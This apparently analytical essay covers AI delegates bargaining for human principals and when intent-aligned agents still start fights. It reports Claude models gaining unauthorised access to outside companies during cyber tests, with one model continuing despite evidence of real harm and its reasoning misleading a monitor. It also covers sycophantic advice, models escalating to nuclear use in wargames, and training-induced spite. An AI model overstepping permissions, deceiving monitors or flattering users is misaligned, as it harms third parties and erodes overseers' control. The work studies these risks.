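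A tougher agent helps only when the other side responds by backing down, as B does when it faces a binding demand for 60. Fershtman and Judd find that when firms sell different products and compete by setting prices, owners discourage sales, because a manager who sets a high price encourages the rival to raise its price too, which benefits both firms.

In the dispute over the prize, A could appoint a delegate that ignores the cost of fighting. This delegate values a fight at 50, while B still values it at 30, so a peaceful split must now give A between 50 and 70. If the delegates settle at the midpoint, A gets 60. If B appoints the same kind of delegate, the only possible settlement is an even split, and both delegates are indifferent between that and a fight. If the delegates were any tougher, no peaceful split would satisfy both. Each delegate's preferences would differ from its principal's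 only because the principal wanted them to.

Strategic delegation works best if the other side can see the agent's instructions and nobody can change them. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, show this with a small game. Player 1 can offer a harsh split, with 2 for itself and 1 for player 2, or a generous one that reverses the shares. Because both get 0 if player 2 rejects, player 2 would accept either offer, so player 1 makes the harsh one.

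Suppose player 2 instead hires an agent and pays it only if it rejects the harsh offer or accepts the generous one. If player 1 can see this contract and knows it is permanent, player 1 makes the generous offer. If player 1 cannot see the contract, either offer can occur in equilibrium. If player 2 and the agent can freely rewrite a contract that covers every outcome, player 2's advantage disappears, because player 1 can foresee that once it has made the harsh offer, player 2 and the agent would both gain by letting the agent accept it.

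However, the advantage can survive if player 2 cannot see the offer. The agent might then ask for new terms that would let it accept a harsh offer, but player 2 refuses because it cannot tell whether the offer was harsh or the agent is trying to keep more of a generous one. A principal that learns about a dispute only through its delegate could be in the same position. Bester and Sákovics, in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, find that the commitment also remains partly effective if changing the agent's contract takes time.

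Delegation can waste value even when the two sides eventually agree. *Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2021) models a principal that delegates to a biased agent with private knowledge of what an agreement would cost. In some equilibria the two sides agree immediately, but in others they delay inefficiently.

### Handing over control on purpose

A principal can turn an AI delegate into a commitment device by giving up the power to intervene. Suppose A's delegate demands 60 and B's refuses. If A can still intervene, B can expect A to accept 50 rather than fight for an average of 30, so B has little reason to give in. If A can no longer intervene, and B can verify this, B does best to accept 40. A then gains 10 from having given up that power. Schelling described an older version of the tactic, in which a principal sends a messenger so far away that no new instructions can arrive before time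 runs out.

B has the same incentive. If both principals hand over control to delegates that demand 60, and neither knows in time what the other has done, both get 30. Either principal would accept 40 once the clash became clear, but neither can, because both gave up the chance to correct a mistake in order to strengthen their bargaining positions.

The tactic is also dangerous if B suspects that A has kept a secret override that can stop its delegate. Refusing the demand gets B 50 if A steps in and an expected 30 if A cannot, so B does better to refuse than to accept 40 whenever it puts the chance of an override above one half. If B refuses and A has no override, a fight follows. A would therefore need to prove that no override exists anywhere in its systems, which could be much harder than proving that its delegate has certain instructions.

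These risks give A a good reason to keep control, especially if it expects its delegate to make mistakes. But a principal that expects its rival to back down may still see a working off switch as a weakness. The usual wish for human oversight then conflicts with the wish for a strong bargaining position, even when the AI is trying to do what its principal wants.

### When a principal would disown the clash

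A clash between two demands for 60 can result from a reasonable risk that turned out badly, like the fight that followed when A demanded 90 from an opponent whose cost it did not know. If the evidence at deployment supported a 30% chance that B would demand 60, a principal that cares only about its average payoff would endorse the higher demand, knowing that it would lead to a fight 30% of the time.

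The principal would again have reason to disown the decision if its delegate had misjudged the odds. An estimate of 0.3 would be especially hard to defend if both sides used copies of the same AI model. B's delegate would probably follow the same reasoning as A's and also demand 60, so A's delegate would realistically be choosing between both sides demanding 60, which is worth 30 to A, and both demanding 40, which is worth 50.

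The harm from a fight matters even more. Let *F* be what a fight is worth to A's principal on average. Demanding 60 gains 10 if B demands 40, and loses 40 − *F* if B demands 60. The higher demand is therefore better only when

*q* < 10 / (50 − *F*)

With *F* at 30, this gives the original limit of 0.5. If a fight is worth 0, the limit falls to 0.2. If a fight is a catastrophe worth −950, the delegate should demand 60 only if the chance of a clash is below 1%. So when conflict would be very destructive, a principal would rarely endorse a firm demand made without knowing the other side's, because the possible gain is so much smaller than the possible loss.

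A's delegate can also make the mistake of committing too early. If it could have waited to learn more without giving B an advantage, its principal would have wanted it to wait. But if B was about to bind itself to 60, waiting would have left A with 40, and the principal might have preferred the risk of committing early.

### Reasons to doubt that capable agents would rush

Kokotajlo argues that even an AI capable enough to foresee the disaster will commit sooner than would otherwise be wise, because it will weigh the benefits of further thought against the advantage of committing early. But his argument works only if the rival can learn about the early commitment, or predict it, before making its own. As Schelling stressed, a commitment has to be visible and understandable to be useful. A delegate that binds itself before anyone can inspect it takes on the full risk of a clash and may gain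 nothing in return. A capable delegate therefore has a strong reason to delay committing, at least until its rival would be able to check the commitment.

For A to gain from committing first, B's delegate must also be willing to yield. If B's delegate will reliably refuse any share below 50, binding A's delegate to 60 gets A only 30, so A has no reason to race. Kokotajlo accepts that in everyday life, reputation usually outweighs the gains from giving in to threats, since a victim who gives in once may invite more demands. A policy of refusal can remove the reward for committing first, but it is itself a commitment, and two delegates with different standards of fairness could still clash, as in the example of the AGIs that punish bullying.

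Costly threats are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why this may not carry over to AGI. An AI could make a lasting commitment by changing its code, other agents might find its threats more credible, and its victims might be less able to retaliate. Concern for reputation might also be weaker if threats were devastating, or if an AI believed that other powerful agents would exploit any sign of weakness. He does not estimate how large the difference would be.

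Another objection is that an AI that fell for the argument "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments for haste, and so would be too incompetent to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it. The objection is weakest when rivals do yield to early commitments, because committing early is then a sound strategy rather than a sign of gullibility.

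Capable agents might also make commitments that specify what to do if their demands clash. Clifton suggests a hierarchy in which agents agree to try a second bargaining process if their first commitments prove incompatible, then a third if the second fails. In the demand game, both delegates could bind themselves to 60 but add that they will split the prize evenly after a clash if the other has made the same commitment. Each would then get 50 after a clash instead of 30. This works only if both delegates include compatible fallback rules. If A's delegate will settle for an even split but B's still insists on 60 in the second round, their demands remain incompatible.

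## When the AI misjudges how much its principal wants to fight

The delegates that both demanded 60 knew what their principals wanted but were wrong about each other. A delegate may also misjudge how bad its own principal thinks a conflict would be, or how its principal wants to reason about disputes, such as how much weight to give the rival's point of view. Clifton and colleagues count both errors as failures to understand cooperation-relevant preferences.

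### Refusing an offer the principal would have taken

In the dispute over the prize worth 100, suppose B makes a final offer of 40. Fighting would cost A 20, so A expects 50 − 20 = 30 from a fight and would take the offer. But A's delegate has inferred that fighting would cost its principal only 5. It values a fight at 50 − 5 = 45, so it refuses the offer and fights. A ends up with 30 on average instead of 40, and B with 30 instead of 60.

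The delegate knew the odds and was trying to do what A wanted, but it misjudged A's attitude to losses. Part of the cost of 20 may be money, but part may be how much A minds casualties, disruption or a ruined relationship, which no accounts record. The size of the error also matters, because the delegate would have accepted at any estimate of the cost above 10.

Deals are still possible despite this mistake. In the delegate's view, A's share must lie between 45 and 70, so B could have offered 46 and kept 54, far more than the 30 it expects from a fight. If B had known what the delegate believed, it would have made that offer, and A would have gained from the error much as it would from deliberately appointing a tough delegate. The fight happens because B bases its offer on A's actual preferences and cannot see that the delegate has misjudged them. Deals would be impossible only if the delegate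 thought A would enjoy fighting enough to outweigh B's cost of 20. Clifton makes the same point about conflict-prone preferences in general, arguing that they shrink the range of acceptable deals and so make hidden information, weak commitments and clashing demands more dangerous.

A delegate can also overestimate A's cost of fighting. If it inferred a cost of 45, it would accept an offer of 10, although A would rather fight for an expected 30. A would lose 20 on average, twice as much as from the needless fight, but this error causes no conflict, so a principal that only investigates unwanted fights would never notice it.

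### Why the cost of fighting is hard to infer

A delegate may have watched its principal make thousands of purchases but never seen it decide whether to go to war. Even when the principal does act in a dispute, its behaviour can have several explanations. Suppose A once refused an offer of 40 in a similar dispute over something worth 100. A may have given itself a 50% chance of winning and expected to lose 5 by fighting, or given itself a 65% chance and expected to lose 20. Either way, A would value a fight at 45 and refuse. If the true chance was 50% and A overestimated it, a delegate that assumes A judged the odds correctly will wrongly conclude that A hardly minds fighting.

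Clifton considers human preferences especially hard to infer when several agents are involved, because the observer has to work out what the person believed about the other agents and allow for biases specific to situations where interests partly conflict.

One such bias is people's tendency to judge what is fair in a way that favours their own side. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed studies of this bias in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*. In some of the experiments, researchers randomly assigned participants to act as plaintiff or defendant in a legal dispute. The bias came from evaluating the information selectively. It caused negotiations to break down, and correcting for it reduced the number of breakdowns. Babcock and Loewenstein also found the bias in a field study of wage negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

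A principal with this bias will pass it on through feedback. If A believes that it deserves 60, it may mark down a draft settlement at 50 as weak, and a delegate trained on many such marks may learn that A would rather fight than take 50. The experiments with corrected bargainers suggest that many people would not stand by their tougher position after thinking it over. Those experiments concern lawsuits and wages, though, and a principal facing a war might be more or less careful.

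The principal may also be bluffing, and its delegate may hear the same tough talk as its rival. Suppose that 20% of principals in A's position have a cost of 5 and 80% have a cost of 20. All of the low-cost principals talk tough, and so do 70% of the high-cost ones. Of those who talk tough, only 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.56), or about 26%, have the low cost. A delegate that allows for this puts A's expected cost at about 16, values a fight at about 34 and accepts the offer of 40, while one that takes the tough talk literally puts the cost at 5 and refuses.

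If A privately tells its delegate how much it would really lose in a fight, B might find out and offer less. B could learn this by stealing the delegate's files or by inspecting the delegate, which some schemes for binding promises require. A cautious principal might therefore withhold this information from its delegate, even though the delegate needs it most.

### Advice that makes the principal more hawkish

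A delegate could correctly estimate the losses from a fight and still misread how A wants to think about the dispute. A may want to hear the strongest version of B's case, sleep on any decision to escalate, and ask what a neutral party would consider fair. The delegate believes A only wants to win, so its briefings cover B's provocations and ways to make B back down. Even if the briefings contain nothing false, A will gradually come to see B as they describe it if they are A's main source of information about B. A then gives harsher instructions, which the delegate takes as confirmation that it understood A all along.

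The same loop can make a wrong estimate of A's cost correct by changing A. Suppose the delegate writes its briefings as if A would lose only 5 by fighting, and each briefing moves A's own view of the cost one fifth of the remaining way from 20 towards 5. A puts the cost at 17 after one briefing, 14.6 after two, and about 9.9 after five. By then A values a fight at slightly more than 40, so A itself would refuse B's offer. An auditor who compared the delegate's estimate with A's stated view would see the error shrink from 15 to about 5, although the delegate's estimate had stayed at 5 and only A's view had changed.

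The loop is weaker if A also influences the delegate. If the delegate moved its estimate one fifth of the way towards A's view after each briefing, the estimate and A's view would converge at 12.5. A would then value a fight at 37.5 and still take the 40. The danger is greatest when the delegate influences its principal faster than it learns from its principal.

If A approves a fight after five such briefings, the fight is still unendorsed, because A's opinions were formed in a way that it never asked for and would have rejected, and that left out what it would have wanted to hear. Some changes of mind are legitimate, though. If A had correctly learned from the briefings that a fight would be less destructive than it feared, it might have welcomed that correction in advance.

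### Experiments with agreeable advice

Language models tend towards sycophancy, meaning that they agree with, flatter or validate their users too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on the effects of sycophancy, including whether it makes people more stubborn in ordinary quarrels. A later version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, which brought the total number of participants to 2,405.

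Researchers found that, on average, 11 AI models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 cases where a Reddit community had decided that the user was in the wrong, the models still endorsed the user's behaviour 51% of the time.

In the experiments, participants received either a sycophantic reply that endorsed their behaviour or one that disapproved of it. Two experiments used imagined quarrels. In the third, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a model for eight turns. The sycophantic model in this experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did. Participants then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table compares the ratings after sycophantic and disapproving replies.

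| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic setting, live chat, where the sycophantic model left people about one point more confident that they were right and half a point less willing to make amends, on seven-point scales. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to either judgment. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of participants who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic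 ones.

The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. This fits the loop described above, in which a briefing hardens a principal's position by leaving things out. The finding was exploratory, so it only suggests a mechanism.

People rated the sycophantic replies that hardened their stance as 9% to 15% better, trusted the model more and were more willing to return to it. Some described the model as objective or fair, and those who saw it as more objective were more strongly affected. If A chose between two delegates after a trial period, it might well pick the one that would later lead it into a fight. Developers who train models on user ratings could make the same choice on a larger scale.

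The experiments have no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more conciliatory. All the participants were in the United States, and the quarrels were fairly minor. The experiments measured intentions after one exchange, so they don't show whether the effect builds up over months of advice. The results support the half of the loop in which advice influences the principal, but nobody tested whether a model would then treat a user's new certainty as evidence of what the user had wanted from the start.

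Sycophancy sometimes comes from misreading what the user wants, but not always. A model might validate its user because it mistakenly believes the user wants support rather than an honest opinion, in which case it is trying to help. But if it validates its user to earn a high rating, whatever the user wants, it is pursuing something else and is not intent-aligned, even though its replies could be identical.

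### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments that put language models in charge of simulated countries also give some idea of how a delegate might act when its instructions leave the principal's attitude to war open. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) reported an early one in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. As Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, eight simulated nations, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 days. Each simulation began in a neutral situation, after an invasion or after a cyberattack, and the nations chose from 27 actions. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

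All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The other four were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, all of which are now several generations old.

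Elbaum and Panter also summarise a study in which Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 geopolitical scenarios. The models acted most aggressively when they played the United States or the United Kingdom. A delegate might similarly infer how hawkish its principal is from who the principal is, without any evidence of what that principal wants in the current dispute.

Newer models have not been reliably more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games across seven scenarios, including a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action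 that could differ from it. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided.

The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender, scored −95, to all-out strategic nuclear war, scored 1,000. The models saw verbal descriptions of the actions but not the scores. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each of four escalation levels.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
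|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes raised a chosen action by up to three steps, which accounts for both cases in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model ever selected any of the eight concession options, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

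In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game, while in scenarios with a deadline it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave it a tendency toward restraint that pressure could override, but he could not confirm this from outside OpenAI. He also notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, a principal that tested GPT-5.2 only in scenarios without deadlines would have had no warning of how it would act under a deadline.

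The rules may explain some of the escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A model that never conceded may simply have been playing to win. Payne answers a different objection, that the Cold War setting led the models to imitate history. He points out that each model played both sides in its own style, and that models behaved very differently in the same setting. This is good evidence that the setting did not determine the results, but it doesn't address the scoring, which rewarded escalation in every game.

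Small changes in instructions can greatly affect how much a model escalates. Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario from the 2024 experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. With the original instructions, the average escalation score was 6.37. The score fell by 28% when they asked the model to write down, before acting, private thoughts on how to balance the nation's objectives against the risk of provoking others. It fell by 57% when those thoughts had to cover strategies for de-escalation, and the model took no nuclear actions. Giving the model a summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Making the model's output less random, without changing the instructions, reduced it by up to 48%.

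Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result comes from one model with ten runs per condition, and the nations still escalated as the game went on. The finding is encouraging for a principal in one respect, because both of the effective requests were about how to reason about a dispute, which is what a delegate may misread, and each added fewer than 50 words to about 1,800. The principal would still have to realise that the instruction was needed. A lower score also does not necessarily mean that a delegate served its principal better, because the game did not measure whether nations achieved their objectives. A delegate that accepted 10 for A would also score as very peaceful.

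These simulations cannot show that a model misread its principal, because no real principal had anything at stake. In one of Payne's games, Claude justified a nuclear threat by citing its assigned role as aggressor and the scenario's warning that "this opportunity may not come again", but there was no real leader who could say whether the brief called for that threat. A direct test would need people whose views are known. Researchers could ask participants for the smallest share they would accept rather than fight, let a model estimate it from their past messages, and measure how often the model refused offers that they would have taken. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds nuclear proliferation and arms control to the range of simulated decisions, but more scenarios would not make up for the lack of a real principal.

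### Spite learned in training

A delegate could also refuse the offer of 40 because training has made it spiteful. Clifton warns that this can happen when developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, because an agent can then improve its ranking by giving up some of its own reward to harm a rival. Biologists and economists have studied how evolution can favour spite for the same reason.

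Suppose that training favours agents with a high value of *r*<sub>1</sub> − *αr*<sub>2</sub>, where *r*<sub>1</sub> is the agent's own reward, *r*<sub>2</sub> is its rival's, and *α* measures how much the rival's reward counts against the agent. The agent can cooperate, which gives both sides 10, or sabotage, which gives it 8 and its rival 2. An agent selected for its own reward alone will cooperate, but training favours sabotage whenever *α* is above 0.25. With *α* at 0.5, for example, cooperation scores 10 − 5 = 5 and sabotage scores 8 − 1 = 7.

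If the agent keeps this goal after A deploys it, it values B's offer of 40 at 40 − 0.5 × 60 = 10, because B would keep 60. It values a fight at 30 − 0.5 × 30 = 15, so it fights. A ends up with 10 less on average than if the agent had accepted the offer, the same loss as when its delegate inferred a cost of 5.

Only the delegate with the wrong estimate is intent-aligned. The spiteful one may know that fighting costs A 20 and that A would take the 40, but it is pursuing its own goal. If both delegates learned A's true cost, the mistaken one would accept the offer and the spiteful one would still refuse. Such spite is therefore a failure of alignment, and it falls outside the claim that intent-aligned systems can start fights their principals would reject. Clifton proposes finding and removing the training environments that reward spite, where this does not make the agents less competitive.

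The boundary may be hard to locate in practice, because competitive training could also teach a delegate something false about people. A delegate that wants only to serve A, but has come to believe that principals generally enjoy seeing their rivals lose, would also refuse the 40. It would be misreading A's preferences, and would correct the mistake once it had convincing evidence that A does not enjoy seeing rivals lose.

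## When asking the principal does not prevent the conflict

The delegate refused B's offer of 40 because it thought A would lose only 5 in a fight, but it could have asked A first. An intent-aligned AI should check what its principal wants whenever it can, especially before an irreversible step such as starting a destructive fight.

Even a delegate with a mistaken estimate of A's cost of fighting can calculate that asking is worthwhile. Suppose it sees an 80% chance that the cost is 5 and a 20% chance that it is 20. A fight is then worth 45 or 30 to A, which averages 42, so a delegate that doesn't ask will refuse the offer of 40. If it asks, it will fight if the cost is 5 and accept the offer if the cost is 20, for an average of 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 40 = 44. Asking is worth 2, so the delegate should ask unless the interruption would reduce A's payoff by more than that.

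Clifton and colleagues nevertheless expected asking the principal to fail under six conditions, listed in *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the last post of their Center on Long-Term Risk sequence. The principal may be out of reach, or events may move too fast for a reply. The delegate may have corrupted the principal's values. Both may be wrongly confident that the delegate has understood the principal. The principal may have deliberately given up the power to intervene, or an old design choice may have left fighting as the best remaining option. A better rule about asking would prevent much of the false confidence and would help when the principal is out of reach or time is short. It would do little about the other three conditions once a dispute has begun.

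### Nobody to ask, or no time to ask

Suppose B's final offer expires at midnight and A, who owns a small firm, is in surgery. A can prepare by naming a deputy and a default for when the deputy is unavailable too. If the default is to accept anything above 30, the delegate will never start a fight that A would have wanted to avoid. But if B learns of the default, it can wait until A is away, or cut A's line of communication, and offer 31. Raising the threshold to 40 protects A better against this tactic, but leads to a fight if B offers 35. A rule can therefore stand in for an absent principal, but it either weakens A's bargaining position or risks a fight that A would have wanted to avoid.

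Lack of time is harder to deal with when there is an advantage in striking first. If an attacker wins with probability 0.65, it expects 45 and a defender 15, so an even split holds. Suppose A's delegate then sees signs that B may be about to attack. Let *q* be the chance that B strikes before A can answer a question. If B does not strike, the split holds and A keeps 50. The delegate expects

- 45 from attacking at once
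- 15*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 − 35*q* from asking and waiting

Attacking without asking is better for A when *q* is above 1/7, or about 14%. If *q* grows by two percentage points with every minute of waiting, A's delegate does better to attack whenever getting an answer would take more than about seven minutes. B's delegate can make the same calculation, and the risk that A will strike first makes B's delegate more likely to attack. Both principals might have preferred to call each other, but the fight could start before either did.

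A standing order never to attack on a warning alone would work without a call. It would lower A's expected payoff from 45 to 39.5 at a *q* of 0.3. But if B could verify the order, B's delegate would have less reason to attack out of fear, and *q* would fall. Such an order works best when both sides adopt it.

*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that because people want conflicting things, AI systems that serve them faithfully will have conflicting aims too, and will act far too quickly for existing human methods of resolving conflict. It adds that no AI can settle these disputes, because the people on the other side have not agreed to let it, and concludes that conflicts are likely to spiral out of control. That conclusion is too strong. The argument does show that principals would need to agree early on a procedure that runs at machine speed, but they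 could do this, just as firms name an arbitrator in a contract before any dispute arises.

There is little evidence on speed and escalation. In a 2020 wargame by RAND, a US research organisation, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but people had to imagine how such systems would behave. Payne's simulated crises used real models, and GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons far more often in scenarios with a deadline. This suggests that deadlines can change a model's choices. But the games ran in turns and had no human principals, so they don't show whether a model would act before its principal could respond. Even without a threat of attack, competition can leave no time for questions, as in the AI researcher Andrew Critch's example of a company that abolishes its check-ins.

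### Answers that do not help

A delegate may have plenty of time to ask its principal and still get an answer the principal would once have rejected. Suppose five one-sided briefings have convinced A that a fight would cost it less than 10. The delegate asks whether to refuse B's offer of 40, and A says yes. Asking more often could make this worse, because the delegate writes the questions, and a question that begins with a list of B's provocations can sway A in the same way as the briefings.

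Changing whom the delegate asks would help more. On the day of deployment, A could record that it would accept anything above 30. A could also require that any departure from that figure be preceded by advice from someone the delegate does not brief. This would reveal that A's view had changed, but not whether the change was legitimate.

In another dispute, A and B have each disabled their override to make their demands for 60 believable, and the demands clash. A rule that let each delegate consult its principal in an emergency would have prevented the fight, but it would also have given each side a reason to hold out against the other's demand.

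Finally, suppose A saved money years ago by buying a delegate whose promises nobody can verify. When B prepares to fight, the delegate asks A whether to strike first. A says yes, which is the right choice given the options left. The time to consult A was before the purchase. A rule about irreversible steps should therefore cover not only attacks but also choices that rule out later agreements, such as buying a cheaper system, even though these may not look like decisions about war.

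### When both sides are sure

In the first example, the delegate was 80% sure that A's cost was 5, and asking was worth 2. Whenever the delegate is confident enough to fight without asking, asking is worth 10 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is its confidence that the cost is 5. At 99% confidence, asking is worth only 0.1. If answering would take attention worth 0.5 to A, the delegate won't ask, and if it is wrong about the cost, A will lose 10. A won't volunteer a correction either if A is equally sure that the delegate understands.

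Even a delegate that asks may not uncover the mistake. Suppose A and the delegate agree that fighting is a last resort, but A means that it is allowed only after arbitration has failed, while the delegate thinks it is allowed once B has refused two offers. When the delegate asks whether it may now use the last resort, A says yes, assuming arbitration has failed. A better rule could prevent this by requiring the delegate to ask before every irreversible step, however confident it is, and to describe exactly what it will do and what has already been tried.

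Recent security tests offer a possible real case. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The models were told to find hidden information on a simulated network and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reported that two of the organisations had not known about the breaches until Anthropic contacted them.

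Anthropic at first explained the breaches as an honest mistake. By its account, the models believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, and the failure was more operational than one of alignment. If so, the models and their operators were both confident and wrong, and asking might not have helped. If a model had asked whether it was on the real internet, its operators would probably have said no, because they believed that themselves. Asking whether it could attack a particular named company would have been more likely to expose the error.

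By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed two alignment failures: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. It also withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because it had relied too heavily on what the models said. Its researchers had since questioned the models at various points in the recorded tests and rerun parts of the tests with altered evidence.

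Claude Opus 4.7 best fits the idea of false confidence. Asked whether its target was a real company, it said yes 89% of the time, and it also claimed to have permission 75% of the time. When researchers asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it did not. Its reasoning had questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

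| Evidence shown to Opus 4.7 | Reruns in which it acted against the target |
|---|---|
| Original evidence | about 69% |
| A record suggesting that the company was real | about 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | about 23% |
| A note in the user's turn forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed that it was acting within its instructions, and a clear answer from its operator would probably have stopped it.

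The same explanation does not work for Claude Mythos 5, because weakening its belief that it was in a simulation hardly changed its behaviour. It repeatedly stated this belief in its reasoning. When researchers made it clearer that the belief was false, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found this incident the most worrying.

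The other two cases are mixed. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. In most reruns it kept going, so stopping may have been luck. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times, and also went on to break into outside systems that it described as part of the exercise. This incident began more like a case of an absent principal than one of false confidence, because the model was trying to stop and had no working way to do so.

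Anthropic's account supports the view that Opus 4.7, and perhaps the early Opus 4.6, sincerely believed it had permission but did not check. It does not support this view of Mythos 5. This difference matters because an AI that twists the evidence to justify finishing its task may not be trying to do what its principal wants, in which case it is not intent-aligned. None of the incidents was a dispute between delegates, and the analysis comes from the company that built the models. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* described an agreement for METR, an independent research organisation, to investigate for an initial eight weeks.

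Anthropic found that an automated monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% without the reasoning. A principal that hears about a dispute only from its delegate could be misled in the same way.

The other concerns training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chose the one its employees found much more usable. That version's training had penalised unnecessary clarifying questions and left out some exercises meant to teach appropriate boundaries. Anthropic thinks the missing exercises probably contributed to the misalignment, but it did not blame the penalty. Still, users dislike needless interruptions, and a delegate trained to avoid them might also fail to ask when the stakes are high.

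Anthropic now asks outside testers to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. The instruction still applies if the model discovers that it does have access. For the same reason, A should tell its delegate not to attack without approval, not merely that no attack will be necessary.

### A market where nobody asked

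In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI delegates could not consult anyone once trading began. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received a budget of $100 and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents based on Claude then bargained for them over the company's messaging system. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. In a survey, participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

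One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic was struck by how accurately Claude had modelled his taste, but the agent lacked the information that he already had that snowboard, which he could have supplied in a few seconds.

Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether their goods sold or on what they paid as buyers. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, mostly because they had set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic controlled for asking prices, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

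The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it randomly assigned some participants Claude Haiku 4.5 and the rest Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

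The 186 deals are weak evidence of how delegates would handle a dispute. If a sale fell through, both sides kept what they had, and neither could attack the other. An agent told to drive a hard bargain therefore risked losing a cheap item, whereas A's delegate risks a fight. An agent could also try another seller, but A and B can bargain only with each other. The participants were colleagues spending their employer's money, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

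The disadvantages people failed to notice are more relevant, because consultation can correct a delegate only if the principal recognises a bad result or plan. These participants often missed the difference even though they could compare their results across four runs. A principal in a single dispute will not see how a better delegate would have done.

### Why the two failures can come together

In the fault tree, unendorsed conflict requires both an error by the delegates and a failure of consultation. Consultation would therefore be a strong second safeguard if the two failures were independent. Suppose, using invented figures, that a delegate makes a serious bargaining error in 10% of disputes and consultation fails in 10%. If these failures are independent, both happen in 1% of disputes.

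But time pressure can cause both bargaining errors and failed consultation. A delegate in a hurry is more likely to misjudge its rival and less likely to reach its principal. Suppose bargaining errors occur in 10% of disputes, and consultation fails in 60% of those disputes and about 4% of the others, or 10% overall. Both failures then occur together in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of disputes. Multiplying the two overall rates would give only 1%, because it assumes the failures are independent.

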